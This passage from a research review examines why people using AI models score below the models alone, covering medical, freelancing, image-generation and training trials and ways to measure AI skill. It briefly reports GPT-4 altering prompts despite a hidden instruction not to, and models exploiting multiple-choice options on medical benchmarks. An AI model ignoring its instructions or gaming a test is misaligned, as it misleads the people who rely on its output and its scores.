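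Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions. The models mentioned at least one in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. On average, about 26 percentage points of the loss arose because the model did not mention a relevant condition. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Incomplete information from users explains part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16 of them. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user whose scenario involved gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

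The models also made mistakes. Two people described almost the same headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about that, so it is hard to say whether the user or the model was at fault.

The second loss came from participants choosing badly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 per cent of them were correct. Participants listed 1.3 conditions in their final answers, and 39 per cent of those were correct, so they chose only slightly better than chance. Two users seem to have trusted the model because it came across as a confident person.

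The researchers then replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o, which they told to play patients without medical knowledge and describe their symptoms in plain language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, which was far better than the real participants but 34 percentage points below the models that received the written scenario directly. Much of the loss can therefore occur when one language model describes the case to another, with no human user involved. The simulations were a poor substitute for people, because their scores on the scenarios did not predict which ones real participants would find hard.

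### Studies with stronger models

Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether users would benefit or the gap would widen. Later trials have used much stronger models, mostly with doctors.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 physicians and trainees to diagnose difficult kidney cases. The right diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2 per cent of their answers without AI and 57.5 per cent with suggestions from GPT-5. For GPT-5 alone, the figure was 77.1 per cent.

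These participants answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. They wrote no prompts, so poor prompting cannot explain any of the 20-point gap. In 178 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, and participants corrected their answer in only 85 of these. The benefit of AI did not differ significantly with how often participants used language models, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

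*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested open conversation instead. Its 2026 version describes a trial in which 101 American doctors wrote plans for the kinds of cases that general doctors refer to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but doctors who used AI still scored below the leading models alone. Some doctors with access didn't use the chatbot at all. Those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case, and sending more messages did not predict a better score. Doctors often left useful recommendations from GPT-5.4 out of their plans.

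The size of the gap varied in other trials with doctors. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which a model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors, whether or not the doctors had access to it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 90 per cent, doctors following two structured ways of working with AI scored 85 and 82 per cent, and doctors with conventional resources scored 75 per cent.

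A system that asks better questions can also reduce the loss without any change in its users. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a Google chatbot to discuss real symptoms. One version let users lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed users before reaching a diagnosis, and were about 28 per cent more accurate on average among users whose diagnosis the researchers could check. Because assignment was random, the difference came from the chatbot's design. The study scored the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, so it doesn't show whether interviewing also reduces the second kind of loss that Bean and colleagues found.

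Outside medicine, *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) compared people and language models at instructing a model to arrange a page. Teams with a human instructor matched the target layout less closely than teams made up only of models. The difference came mainly from the proportions of individual elements, which are hard to put into words. People described the layout bit by bit, whereas most models described all of it in their first message.

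The gap persists with models as recent as GPT-5.4. It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. It was about 60 points for the public with 2024 models and 20 points for kidney specialists and other doctors with GPT-5, but the two studies also differ in almost every other way. The clearest test would be to give Bean and colleagues' scenarios to members of the public with a newer model, which none of these trials did.

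### What else the gap contains

Domain knowledge affects how well people recognize a correct suggestion. Participants in the Oxford study chose among conditions that many of them knew little about, and the biology novices had the same difficulty with harder material. Teaching participants to prompt would help the model give better answers, but they might still reject those answers.

Trust and effort matter too. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was the stronger partner, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Many of these experiments used systems that gave a prediction without being prompted, so a gap is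 normal when a strong AI advises a weaker person, even if no prompting is involved. As for effort, participants in the Oxford study received £2.25 and were not ill, and someone with a real and frightening headache might have described it more fully.

The form of the answer can also favour the model. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. A model that lists six conditions has more chances to match than a participant who lists one. Wu and colleagues scored plans partly on completeness, which may lower the score of a doctor who leaves out routine advice as too obvious to write down. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by giving doctors and models nearly the same instructions.

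Multiple-choice questions also raise a model's score, because the options include the right answer. According to *MedRoundsQA* (2026), much of the accuracy of language models on medical questions comes from exploiting the answer choices. When GPT-4o had to question a simulated patient in 60 difficult cases, it diagnosed 28 per cent correctly, compared with 48 per cent for doctors doing the same. A baseline measured on written cases leaves out the work of gathering the facts of the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's vague worry and a description that a doctor could use the "preformulation gap". Real patients have no written case to paste, so part of the difference in the Oxford study between the model alone and people using it reflects an advantage that no user would have, however skilled.

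A baseline also depends on how researchers prompt the model. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, researchers gave the models most of the written questions without worked examples or special coaching. Better prompting would probably have raised the models' scores and widened the gap without any change in the participants' performance. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the performance of general-purpose models but worsened that of specialized medical tools. In the longest biology task, two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero, so the models' average score partly reflects their safeguards.

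Comparing participants with the best model also puts them at a disadvantage, because researchers identify that model after marking the answers, whereas participants had to choose one without knowing the scores. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, participants used many models, and the most popular, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of their messages. Even a proficient user could not have known which model would do best on an unpublished test. A fairer baseline would weight each model's score by how much participants used it.

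Suppose a model alone scores 80 per cent and people using it score 50. Some of the 30-point gap may come from vague prompts, some from rejecting good advice, and some from a scoring rule that favours long lists. The same gap could appear among expert chatbot users who know nothing about the subject. The gap is a reason to investigate how people used the model, starting with conversations and notes like those from the Oxford study.

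### Skilled users can land on either side

A user with a model can score higher than the model alone, because the user can add information, notice a mistake, run a test or combine answers from several models. Wu and colleagues calculated that if doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's contributions, because each contained things the other lacked. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, when the person alone did better than the AI alone, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations.

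In the script trial, Tom could exceed the 90 per cent baseline because he can send the model the new error message if its first answer fails, while the baseline allows only one reply. A safety team that treats the model's score on a single attempt as the worst case could therefore underestimate what a practised user would achieve. Letting the model make repeated attempts with the same tools would give a stronger baseline, but would still leave out whatever the user knows.

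The baseline also doesn't set a minimum for skilled users. Tom could match it by pasting in all the relevant information and accepting the reply, but only if he had that information and knew the model was more reliable than he was. Someone good at prompting may still override correct answers on an unfamiliar subject. Practised users also tend to break a problem into parts, which helps with some models and tasks but can leave out context with others. A high model-alone score therefore doesn't guarantee that training participants would raise uplift to the same level.

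### Tasks a model cannot do alone

Physical work usually has no model-alone baseline. A language model can write instructions for growing cells but can't carry them out, so researchers running a trial like Active Site's have no model-alone score to compare with the participants' success rate. They could ask a technician to follow the model's instructions exactly, but the technician would probably correct small errors from habit. They could also connect the model to laboratory robots, but the result would then depend partly on the robots.

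A written test is easier to arrange, but it measures a different task. A novice can understand correct instructions and still contaminate the cells, and a model that answers written questions well may not recognize what went wrong from a blurred photograph. A written score reflects neither problem, so the difference between the model's written score and participants' laboratory results would not measure how much worse they did because they used the model poorly.

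## Experiments that vary the user and the model separately

When people using a model do worse than the model alone, researchers can't tell how much of the loss comes from a lack of skill at using AI. They can learn more from a crossed design, in which several people each work with the same models. A participant who does well with every model is probably good at using models or good at the task. If everyone does better with one model than with another, that model is probably better.

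Each person needs a new task for each model, because they would remember the answer if they had to fix the same script twice. Researchers should also randomize the order of the models, since people improve with practice and may carry habits over from one model to the next.

### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose person i attempts task t without AI. A simple model of the result is

score = aᵢ − dₜ + noise

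where aᵢ is the person's own ability and dₜ is the difficulty of the task. If the same person has help from model m, the score becomes

score = aᵢ − dₜ + gₘ + sᵢ + hᵢₘ + noise

Here gₘ is the model's average contribution across everyone in the study, and sᵢ is the person's skill with AI, meaning how much more or less than average they gain from models in general. The user-by-model interaction, hᵢₘ, is positive if the person gains more from this model than the sum of gₘ and sᵢ. By convention, sᵢ and hᵢₘ average zero across people.

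Each part requires different data. To estimate difficulty, researchers need several people to do the same tasks. To separate ability from skill with AI, they need people to do some of the work without AI. To distinguish an individual's interaction with a particular model from noise, they also need that person to use each model more than once. Even then, sᵢ is broader than AI proficiency. It includes domain knowledge that helps people judge a model's answers, and it may be high for weak performers simply because they have more room to improve.

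Suppose a newer model raises the success rate in the script trial to 75 per cent for people like Ruth and 90 per cent for people like Tom.

| Users | No AI | Older model | Newer model | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled with AI | 40% | 45% | 75% | 30 points |
| More skilled with AI | 40% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Equal mixture | 40% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 20 points |

Replacing the older model with the newer one adds 20 points when half the users are less skilled and half are more skilled. It adds 26 points when four in five are less skilled, and 14 when four in five are more skilled. Each figure is correct for its own mix of users, so the newer model's contribution has no single value.

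With an equal mixture, gₘ is 22.5 points for the older model and 42.5 for the newer one, and sᵢ is −12.5 points for less skilled users and +12.5 for more skilled ones. Without an interaction, the success rates with the older model would be 50 per cent for less skilled users and 75 per cent for more skilled ones, and with the newer model they would be 70 and 95 per cent. Each of these figures is off by 5 points, and hᵢₘ accounts for the difference.

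The interaction also means that the split of credit between the model and the user depends on which is changed first. Tom succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the newer model, and Ruth 45 per cent of the time with the older one. If Ruth is first given the newer model, the model accounts for 30 of the 45 points between them and Tom's skill for the other 15. If the change in skill comes first, skill accounts for 35 points and the model for 10. The model's share of the gap is therefore 67 per cent in the first case and 22 per cent in the second.

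Part of the interaction comes from measuring gains in percentage points. For less skilled users, the newer model multiplies the odds of success by about 3.7. If it did the same for more skilled users, their success rate would rise from 80 to about 94 per cent, a gain of 14 points, compared with 30 for the less skilled users. The gain is smaller because people who already succeed most of the time have less room to improve. A team that reports an interaction should therefore say whether it measured gains in percentage points or in odds.

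Interactions are also hard to detect, as they were in METR's trial. If each of the four combinations of user and model has the same number of people, the standard error of the interaction is about twice that of the average gain, so detecting an interaction as large as the average gain takes about four times as many people.

A crossed trial randomizes which model people use, but not how skilled they are. Even if people like Tom got better results than people like Ruth with both models, the trial would not show that teaching Ruth to work like Tom would give her the same results.

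### Freelancers working with five AI agents

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to a full crossed design. The study gave 93 American freelancers tasks from their own occupations, such as making spreadsheets and slide decks, and randomly assigned one of five AI agents to each session. The freelancers completed 386 sessions, about four each, and two AI graders scored the results from 0 to 100.

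The researchers treated each score as the sum of the agent's skill, the person's skill and noise. Their method starts with a rough guess for every agent and person, then revises both after each session. If a team scores higher than expected, both estimates rise, and the less certain one rises more. The agents can be compared through people who used more than one of them. If someone scores 80 with one agent and 70 with another on comparable tasks, that person's general skill can't explain the difference.

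This approach has no interaction term, so it treats an agent that suits beginners and one that suits experts as if each helped all users by the same amount. The freelancers also did no tasks without AI, so the estimate of a person's skill combines knowledge of the job with skill at using agents.

Among the three command-line agents, Claude Code did best with users, followed by Codex and then Gemini CLI. When the agents did the tasks alone, they ranked in the reverse order, though their scores were within about two points of each other. Claude Cowork ranked above Claude Code even though both ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cowork has a graphical interface for people who aren't programmers, so an agent's contribution in a study like this can include its interface as well as its model.

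The rankings are less certain than they appear. The statistical model gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that Cowork was better than Claude Code, but when Shao and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their sessions, Cowork came first among the five agents in only 71 per cent of those samples.

The quarter of freelancers with the highest estimated skill did better than the agent working alone in 74 per cent of comparisons, while the lowest quarter did so in 27 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of skill, because the researchers estimated skill from the same sessions. Somebody who was lucky in four sessions would get a high skill estimate and also beat the agent often. Estimating skill from some sessions and testing it on others would avoid this.

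Freelancers who had reported more familiarity with language models beforehand did somewhat better (a correlation of about 0.3). This is evidence that AI skill accounts for some of the difference between people, although they may also have been better at their jobs.

### Measuring two abilities in the same person

An experiment can separate ability at a task from skill with AI by having each person work both alone and with a model. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both now old.

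When tested without users, the two models differed in accuracy by 25 percentage points. The difference shrank to 9 points when people used them, and to 5 when people attempted each question alone before using a model. Users sometimes left out information that the models needed and sometimes noticed the models' mistakes. Llama made more mistakes than the other model. The difference between two models can therefore depend on whether people are using them. Because each person used only one model, the experiment couldn't show whether the same people would have done well with both.

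Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated two abilities for each person using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method places people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. Without accounting for difficulty, a person who happened to get easy questions while using AI might appear to be good at using it.

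Researchers can extend this to AI by estimating two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with a model. Suppose two people each have a 50 per cent chance of answering a question alone, but with the same chatbot one has a 73 per cent chance and the other 88 per cent. An ordinary ability test would rate them equally, even though the chatbot raises one person's chance by 23 percentage points and the other's by 38.

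In data from 667 people, Riedl and Weidmann found that working alone and working with AI were distinct abilities. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People who did better alone also had the best results with AI, but they gained less from it. AI helped particularly on difficult questions. Chang and colleagues tested the same two models, and the data may overlap, so the studies may not be independent evidence.

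Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were better at perspective-taking, or working out what somebody else knows and thinks, did better when working with AI but not when working alone. One would expect this pattern if perspective-taking is part of AI proficiency. It plausibly is, since a user who realizes that the chatbot hasn't seen a file will probably upload it.

The researchers also found that when the same person's perspective-taking rose or fell from moment to moment, so did the quality of the AI's responses. Stable traits such as intelligence can't explain those changes, but something else that varied could, such as how well the person understood a particular question. The researchers didn't randomly assign perspective-taking, so the study doesn't show that teaching it would improve people's results.

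### Running users' prompts on another model

Researchers can also separate the effects of prompts and models by running the same prompts on more than one model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) did this with image generators. Participants tried to reproduce a target image by describing it to one of OpenAI's models. Each had at least ten attempts and a chance of a large bonus, and the study analysed the results of 1,893 participants.

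The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, without telling them which one they had. Software scored how closely each image matched the target. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher, or about 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer.

Some weeks later, the researchers ran the prompts from the DALL-E 2 group and the main DALL-E 3 group on both models. The table shows how much higher each combination of prompts and model scored than DALL-E 2 with its own group's prompts.

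| Prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Written by DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues found that running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 gave 51 per cent of the total improvement. They attribute the other 49 per cent or so to users adapting their prompts to the newer model. The adapted prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, which suggests that the older model couldn't make use of the extra detail.

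Because of that last result, the even split depends on whether the calculation changes the model or the prompts first. If it changes the prompts first, adaptation accounts for only 0.0020 of the improvement, or 12 per cent, and the model accounts for the remaining 88 per cent. About 37 per cent of the improvement is an interaction effect that requires both the better model and the better prompts. The researchers changed the model first, which answers the practical question of what a company would gain by upgrading its model but leaving its prompts unchanged.

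The shares are also imprecise. The reported p value for the effect of adapted prompts, 0.024, implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015. Adaptation could therefore account for a small part of the improvement or most of it.

The experiment measured how people in general changed their prompts in response to a better model. The 49 per cent does not measure how much users' skill matters, because random assignment made the two groups about equally skilled on average. Measuring the effect of skill would require a replay that compared Ruth's prompts with Tom's.

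People adapted their prompts better than GPT-4 did. Its automatic rewriting eliminated 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage, often by adding details that weren't in the target image. GPT-4 also altered 59 per cent of the prompts in the other DALL-E 3 group, despite a hidden instruction not to.

The method may be useful for text, but the percentages probably don't apply to it. Participants could see the target beside each attempt, so they knew at once what was wrong. A novice asking about biology has no correct answer to compare with the reply. The image models also treated each prompt separately, while a chatbot can use earlier messages and ask for missing details. Jahani and colleagues note that they studied only one upgrade of one type of AI over a short period, and that the results might differ for text or programming.

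Conversations are also harder to replay. Researchers can fairly replay a first message on several models, but if Ruth's second message asks about a suggestion from the older model, it may make no sense after the newer model's different reply. Researchers could show each model the whole conversation up to that point, but the newer model would then have to continue from the older one's mistakes, and they still would not learn how Ruth would have replied to better advice.

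### Randomly assigning training

Researchers can test whether AI skill causes larger gains by randomly training some people to use AI and not others. The clearest design also randomizes access to the model, which creates four groups. Researchers can then measure uplift separately for trained and untrained people by comparing those with the model to those without it. The difference between the two uplifts is the effect of training on uplift. The groups without the model matter because the training might also teach something useful about the task itself.

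The 45-minute lesson in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) illustrates this problem because it covered debugging and transforming data as well as how to structure prompts. The experiment compared it with an equally long lesson on reading Python code, which is better than a comparison with no lesson because both groups got the same amount of teaching and attention. The experiment had 58 students but randomized 15 class sessions instead of individuals, so classmates' shared experiences could affect the comparison.

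*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a trial in an introductory programming course that randomly gave students one of four kinds of instruction, ranging from a brief reminder to prompt-writing exercises with automated feedback. Brief instruction improved how students prompted AI for help with learning, so teaching can change people's behaviour. But better prompts don't always produce better work, and the prompting overview given to consultants brought little or no improvement.

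Many experiments with students also measure learning rather than uplift. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some randomly chosen undergraduates use AI while they studied a topic and wrote an essay, then tested everyone without AI, immediately and a week later. Students who had used AI scored higher, and the gains lasted among those who had used it as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. The students chose how to use the AI, so the difference between these two groups doesn't show the effect of teaching a better method. A misuse trial has to measure what people can achieve while they have the model, which may not depend on how much they remember afterwards.

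Another approach gives people more structure instead of more skill. In Anand and Idan's experiment, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, giving students concept maps reduced the spread in their results. A structured aid may do some of what a skilled user would do without it, in which case the benefit could disappear when the aid is removed. *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) describes a design that can test this. Some of its 58 robotics students used a structured interface for two sessions while the rest used ChatGPT freely, and then everyone used ChatGPT freely in a third. If the interface taught students better habits, those who used it should still do better in the third session.

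Experiments that randomly assign people to AI training have so far provided little evidence that skill at using AI causes large gains, but they haven't ruled such gains out, since an hour's lesson can't replace months of practice.

### Trained doctors in Pakistan and untrained doctors in the United States

Comparing two trials with doctors suggests a much larger effect of training. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 did little to improve American doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one possible reason but didn't test this, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out.

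*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a later trial in Pakistan, in which doctors with GPT-4o did far better than doctors without it. All the doctors had received training beforehand. The plan registered in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) required at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating answers. According to LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers were involved, participants completed 20 hours.

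| | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the analysis | 50 | 58 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |

Training probably does not explain the difference of about 25 points in uplift between the two trials. Doctors who used AI scored about the same in both trials, and slightly lower in Pakistan. The difference comes from the doctors without AI, who scored about 31 points lower in Pakistan. Training in how to use ChatGPT is unlikely to have reduced the scores of doctors who then worked without it.

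The two trials also used different models, cases and doctors, and the differences in cases or doctors could explain why the unaided scores were so different. Doctors who score 43 per cent alone have much more to gain from a model than doctors who score 74. The Pakistani trial is strong evidence that trained doctors there benefited from GPT-4o. It included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show how much they would have benefited.

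Even after training, the doctors who used the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model did alone. To measure the effect of the course, the researchers would have needed to train only a random half of the doctors, then give some doctors in each half access to GPT-4o.

A before-and-after comparison cannot replace an experiment that varies the user and the model separately. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* reports that doctors who took a course on AI did better on clinical cases when they used AI afterwards. The improvement combines the effects of the course, access to AI, and having taken a similar test before. Participants also volunteered for the course, and the analysis covered only those who completed both tests, so they were probably keener on AI than other doctors.

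### Whether better models make skill less important

A better model might help unskilled users most, because it can understand a vague request and ask for missing information. It might instead help skilled users most, because they are better at finding and using its new abilities. Jahani and colleagues formalize the first possibility. They assume that the best quality a user will achieve is

Q = 1 − k / (θs)

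where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill at prompting, and k is the cost of effort. Perfect quality is 1.

Suppose k is 0.05 and two users have skills of 0.25 and 0.5. With a model whose capability is 0.4, they score 0.50 and 0.75. Doubling its capability to 0.8 raises their scores to 0.75 and 0.875. The gap halves from 0.25 to 0.125, mainly because the skilled user was already closer to a perfect score.

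The formula applies only when θs is greater than k. Otherwise, the result isn't worth the effort and the user doesn't try. With a much weaker model, or on a much harder task, θ might be only 0.08, and neither user would try. If a better model raises θ to 0.15, the skilled user achieves about 0.33 and the other still doesn't try. Under these assumptions, a better model can therefore widen the gap between the users on tasks that are just becoming possible, then narrow it as the tasks become easy.

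In the image experiment, upgrading to DALL-E 3 improved results more among weaker performers than among stronger ones, which fits the narrowing pattern. The researchers ranked participants by how well they did with the image models, which is closer to a measure of AI skill than job experience is. They found no clear difference in how much weaker and stronger performers gained from adapting their prompts.

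Skill at the job shows a similar pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use no AI or one of 13 language models. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators who had been slower on an initial unaided text took 21.1 per cent less time, and faster ones 4.9 per cent less. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this difference, because it would affect slow translators equally whichever model they had. But translation speed may have little to do with skill at using AI.

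More powerful models can make people faster without improving the quality of their work. In a later experiment with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again assigned each of them one of 13 models or none. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time people took by about 8 per cent. On analytical and writing tasks, though, the quality of their work stayed at about 4.35 out of 7 however powerful the model was. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 or higher on their own, so people often made the model's output worse. A score of 5 would have doubled participants' pay, so many missed a bonus they could probably have earned by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

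Merali concludes that users limit how much of a model's capability turns into better work. If so, better models make skill at using them more valuable, because an unskilled user leaves more capability unused. But skilled users might have received higher scores with the newer models while others received lower ones, and the average of 4.35 would not show this. To find out, researchers would need to measure AI skill beforehand and compare how much skilled and less skilled users gained from stronger models. The result also doesn't hold for all work, since the quality of the translators' work did improve with better models.

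Chatbots may also require less skill if people can hand over a whole task. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, people who used the assistant intensively did well on the business problem regardless of how much time and effort they put in, though they chose how much to use it. When they later worked without AI, these intensive users did substantially better only if they had also put sustained effort into the first task.

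For misuse trials, the most relevant sign of narrowing is Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that 2026 models handle badly written laboratory questions much better than mid-2025 models did. That should help people like Ruth more than people like Tom, who already writes clear requests. It doesn't help a user who rejects good advice or can't carry it out. The freelancers who worked with early-2026 agents still differed widely in their results, although some of that variation came from luck and knowledge of the job. The evidence suggests that better models reduce the need for careful prompting, but skill at judging and using their answers may matter as much as before.

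## Measuring AI proficiency with questionnaires, tests and usage records

To learn whether skilled users gain more from a model, researchers need to measure each participant's AI proficiency before the trial. They can ask participants how often they use AI or how skilled they think they are, test what they know, or score them on a short task with a model. The quickest methods tend to be the least informative. Some people who use a chatbot every day probably work more like Ruth than like Tom, and Ruth might rate her own skill as highly as Tom rates his because she thought the chatbot had fixed her script.

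### Asking people how much they use AI

A typical question would be "On how many of the past seven days did you use a chatbot for work or study?" It takes seconds to answer, and the answer is probably somewhat informative. Freelancers who reported more familiarity with language models did somewhat better with AI agents in Shao and colleagues' study. In the Active Site trial, however, reported experience did not clearly predict who gained more.

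People may not know how much they use AI. One of METR's programmers misreported more than 100 hours with Cursor. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI on simple tasks significantly more often than people predicted they would, with no sign that it saved them time or effort. That result concerns predictions of future use, not recall of past use, but questions about specific, recent occasions are probably more reliable than questions about use in general.

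Researchers could also check questionnaire answers against usage records. For its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of up to 20 sessions each. Anthropic was studying users' views about work. The same method could show how accurately people report their own use, although even accurate reports would measure practice rather than skill.

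### Rating one's own skill

In self-rating questionnaires, people usually rate how much they agree with a series of statements. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave Taiwanese teachers 15 such statements, including "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." The teachers also answered 25 multiple-choice questions covering the same four areas: understanding AI, using it, evaluating it, and ethics. One question was which classroom task best suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more varied, and the correct answer was brainstorming.

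The review *Beyond AI Literacy* reports correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between self-ratings and test scores among the 288 teachers who completed both. Some teachers overestimated their skill and others underestimated it, so researchers can't correct self-ratings by subtracting the same amount from each one.

The review also pooled three other studies that collected self-ratings and test scores from the same people. The average correlation was about 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16. Even at the top of that range, self-ratings would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in test scores. But all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire. The largest also reported a p value that doesn't match its correlation and sample size.

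A low correlation between self-ratings and test scores doesn't show which measure is wrong. Someone may use a chatbot well without having heard of the temperature setting, so the self-rating could be right and the test misleading. To settle this, researchers have to observe how people perform with a model. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) did this with a science task. Students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of the model nor how well they did. A workshop on AI changed the students' behaviour more clearly than their self-ratings. A team that trains its participants therefore can't rely on self-ratings to check whether the training worked.

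Working with AI may make it harder for people to judge how well they are doing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by roughly 3 points, while people overestimated their scores by roughly 4. The programmers in METR's study similarly overestimated their speed. People who believe that most of their AI-assisted tasks went well have little reason to lower their self-ratings.

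Questions about particular habits may work better than questions about overall skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a 13-item questionnaire about how people verify and reflect on AI output, which Lau and colleagues developed in six studies with 1,341 participants. People with higher scores were more accurate at judging claims in a fact-checking task with a GPT model. The questionnaire still relies on self-report, but people can probably remember whether they usually look up sources more easily than they can compare their skill with other people's.

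Acceptance scales, which measure whether people find language models useful and easy to use, are a poor substitute for either kind of question. They measure attitudes, and more skilled people can have less favorable ones. In a study of 800 Israeli adults covered by the same review, people who knew more about how to judge AI-generated information tended to trust generative AI less.

### Testing knowledge of AI

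The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) has 20 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions and dropped five that did not distinguish well enough between high and low scorers. One of the remaining questions describes an AI tool's summary of a paper on screen time and children's attention. Test takers choose whether to accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, check the original paper, or get another AI tool's summary. The best answer is to check the paper, but a person who knows this may still not do it under time pressure.

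*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) measured learners' skill with the GLAT and corrected the scores for guessing. The usual correction for questions with four options subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer. Someone who guessed on all 20 questions would average five right and 15 wrong, for a corrected score of zero.

In a sample of 355 students, the GLAT had a reliability of 0.80, meaning that about 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. Jin and colleagues then tested whether GLAT scores predicted performance with a model. They had 83 students with healthcare backgrounds interpret charts of a nursing exercise, first alone and then, with new data, using a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The table shows how much the score with the chatbot rose for each standard deviation increase in one measure, holding the others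 constant.

| Measured beforehand | Change in score with the chatbot (standard deviations) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| GLAT score | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Self-rated ChatGPT skill | −0.16 | 0.12 |
| Ability to read charts | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| Score on the task without AI | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The GLAT predicted performance and the self-rating did not, which is the most direct evidence for preferring a test to a questionnaire. But this evidence comes from one small study, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the GLAT runs from about 0.01 to 0.43. Everyone did the task alone first, and no group repeated it without AI, so the GLAT may partly have identified people who learn quickly from a first attempt. High scorers did better with the chatbot, but the study does not show that they gained more from it.

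Researchers have tried other tests on broader groups of adults. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes AICOS, a 51-question test, and AICOS-S, a 12-question version that researchers gave to 2,131 German-speaking adults. The median score was 8 out of 12. Figures like these could help a team check whether its participants are unusually knowledgeable or reweight its results to a wider population. The review doesn't report any evidence that AICOS-S scores predict success with a model.

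Both tests are weak at separating good users from excellent ones. The GLAT is most precise for people about 0.8 standard deviations below average. On AICOS-S, a score of 11 puts someone in roughly the top 15 per cent, and only one higher score is possible. A team that wants to know how much a model could help expert users would need harder questions.

### Scoring people on a task with a model

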